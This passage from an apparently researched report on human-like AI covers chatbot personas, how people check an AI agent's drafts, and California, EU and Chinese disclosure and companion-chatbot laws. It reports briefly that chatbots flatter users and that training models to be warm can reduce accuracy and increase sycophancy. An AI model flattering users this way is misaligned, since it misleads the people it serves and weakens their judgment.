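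Removing everything that sounds human from a chatbot's replies could also remove useful information. In *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025), 350 Americans rewrote chatbot replies to sound less human. At least one reader found something human-like in about 80% of the replies. Some thought "maybe" suggested a mind weighing its chances of being right, and some thought the same of "Confidence: 100%". A developer who deleted every such phrase would leave users with no sign of which answers are doubtful. It makes more sense to delete claims that are false of any chatbot, such as having grown up somewhere, and to keep expressions of uncertainty that match the system's accuracy. Also, only 5 of 11 earlier papers that suggested changes to a system's output had tested whether the changes made it seem less human.

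Technology workers also describe practical obstacles. For *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 30 technology workers in the United States. Many said they had no usable guidelines. One engineer asked how anyone could write guidelines for human-like AI without being able to define what being human means, and another pointed out that rules written for one version of a model may not suit the next. A designer had resisted pressure from superiors to add human-like features because the company's own research had found little demand for such features in the system's output. A content manager said that fluent, person-like answers made errors harder to notice.

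These discussions took place in late 2023, and companies may have written more guidelines since. Only four participants worked on training models, so most were describing products they used or adapted.

Developers can also change how the model behaves. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could present the other person's side of a dispute, or ask questions before taking a position. This would address flattery in the model itself, without relying on users to resist it. However, tone and content may be hard to separate. According to the title of a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, training language models to be warm "can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy".

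### A named owner and a personal check

An employer can name one person to answer for each AI agent's work, which gives that person a reason to feel responsible for a budget that a warning or a plainer style does not. For ALEX-3, the record might name a finance manager, list the documents it may draft, and give the manager the power to suspend the agent. The employer can also require whoever receives a draft to check it personally before passing it on, such as by recalculating the totals and comparing the largest items with the ledger.

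Both rules are meant to counter the shift of responsibility that Wiles and colleagues think explains the careless checking. Their experiment tested neither rule, but it did test the simpler remedy of calling the system a tool.

Even in the small subgroup of managers whom that description helped, it left 63 of every 100 errors unfound, so a personal check that only undid the effect of the employee title would not be enough. A second reviewer could achieve more. If two people each find 30% of the errors independently, together they find

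1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%.

Real reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors, so the true figure would be lower. The first reviewer may also be less careful if they know there will be a second. The personal check should therefore come before a second review, not replace it.

A signature alone is weak evidence that someone checked the work. In the experiment on finding defects with a robot partner, people believed they had taken responsibility and still performed much worse. An employer would learn more by asking for the recalculated figures, or by planting a few errors and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. The evidence for feedback is stronger than the evidence for either naming an owner or making checks compulsory. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people followed a misleading adviser far less often once they had seen the correct answers.

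Naming an owner for an AI agent can also be unfair. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people already assign more responsibility to a human whose partner is an AI. An owner who cannot inspect the agent's records or switch it off would take the blame for decisions made by the firm or the developer.

### What the laws require

Legislators have mostly chosen disclosure, but California has a law on titles. AB 489, the California Legislature's *Health care professions* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. California already barred unlicensed people from using terms that imply a health care licence, but those rules explicitly covered only individuals and corporations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025). The new law lets the state enforce them against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such terms in its advertising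 or functions. It also bans wording that implies a licensed human is providing the advice. Each use is a separate violation, so a developer whose chatbot signed every message "Dr Maya" could commit many violations in one conversation. Licensing boards can ask a court to stop the violations.

Experiments better support the ban on implying that advice comes from a licensed human. People rated the same medical answers as more reliable when they thought a doctor had written them, but they trusted an openly artificial "AI nurse" no more than ChatGPT. The law does not cover "financial planner", "Father" or "employee".

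SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), came into force on the same day and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, its operator must give clear notice that it is not. The operator must always tell users it knows to be minors that they are talking to AI, and must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the law does not explain how to apply the reasonable-person test and suggests that cautious companies give the notice anyway.

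In September 2026 California enacted SB 1119, which limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act is broader. It requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The requirement does not cover some law enforcement systems, or cases where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Under the text adopted in 2024, the duty applies from 2 August 2026.

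China's rules go furthest in regulating the relationship between users and AI. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes measures, in force since 15 July 2026, for services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. Providers must tell users that they are not dealing with a real person. They may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, cater excessively to users, or induce emotional dependence. When a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must display a pop-up stating that AI generated the content, and a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) says the two-hour reminder applies to all users, and adds that three major Chinese platforms, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, had recently announced they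 were suspending their AI agent features. Fines are modest, reaching up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) where a violation endangers life or health.

| Law | Limits on titles or personas | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 489 | No terms implying a health licence or a licensed human | None |
| California SB 243 | None | Notice if a reasonable person would be misled; three-hourly reminders for known minors |
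| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | None | Notice unless the use of AI is obvious |
| China's measures | No virtual partners or relatives for minors | Notice to all users; pop-ups on signs of dependence |

None of these provisions would stop an employer from putting ALEX-3 on the organisational chart. SB 243 excludes bots used only for business operations or productivity, and the Chinese measures exclude work assistants. The EU duty covers software that talks to staff, but staff already know that ALEX-3 is an AI.

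Ibrahim and colleagues tested a plain banner similar to the notice in SB 243, and it changed neither trust nor influence. The notice may well still serve its purpose, which is to stop people from mistaking a chatbot for a human, but legislators would be wrong to expect it to make people check a chatbot's advice.

### The case for a persona and against reminders

Akbulut and colleagues warn about human-like AI but also say that its effects are often benign. Conversation makes software easier to use. The content manager who worried about hidden errors liked going back and forth with a chatbot to change a text in small steps, as one would with a colleague. In the six-country experiment, people sent more messages to the most human-like chatbot. The extra messages could help someone practising a language, but a company may also profit from conversations that do the user no good.

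Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which human-like robots in health care made people feel ashamed, and they warn that this shame can make patients reluctant to share important information. A clinic might therefore use a plain form with no persona to ask about embarrassing symptoms, and a friendlier chatbot to encourage exercise.

The right balance probably differs between countries. People responded well to a human-like design in Brazil but badly in Japan, at least when it lacked a warm manner. Tools for reducing human-likeness may also be hard to apply in other languages. The score in *HumT DumT* depends on the English contrast between "he" or "she" and "it", but Japanese speakers often leave the pronoun out.

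The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo object in particular to repeated reminders that a chatbot is not human, which they argue may harm lonely or distressed people. Someone who turned to a chatbot because they had no one else would be reminded, perhaps at a bad moment, that nobody is there. The Replika user who loved a chatbot while knowing it was not real would learn nothing from the reminder and might still be hurt by it.

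This objection applies most strongly to the Chinese rule. Liu Xiaochun, a legal scholar quoted by Xinhua, defends reminders for users who begin to confuse virtual relationships with real ones. But dependence triggers the pop-ups, and a person can depend on a chatbot without being confused about what it is. Akbulut and colleagues report that persistently lonely people are especially likely to form attachments to virtual companions, so the rule may send the most reminders to the people most easily hurt by them.

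The harm is plausible but unproven, and the warning-label experiment cannot settle the question. Its participants had one short conversation under a banner that never interrupted them, the researchers did not select them for loneliness, and the main measures did not include distress. A better trial would recruit adults who already use a companion chatbot heavily and randomly assign them to a reminder to take a break, a reminder that the chatbot is not human, both, or neither. Researchers would track distress, loneliness and hours of use over several weeks and offer support to anyone who got worse. SB 243 puts both reminders into one notice for minors. If the break reminder reduced long sessions by itself, and the not-human reminder only upset people who already knew it, regulators could keep the break reminder and save the other for users who seem confused.
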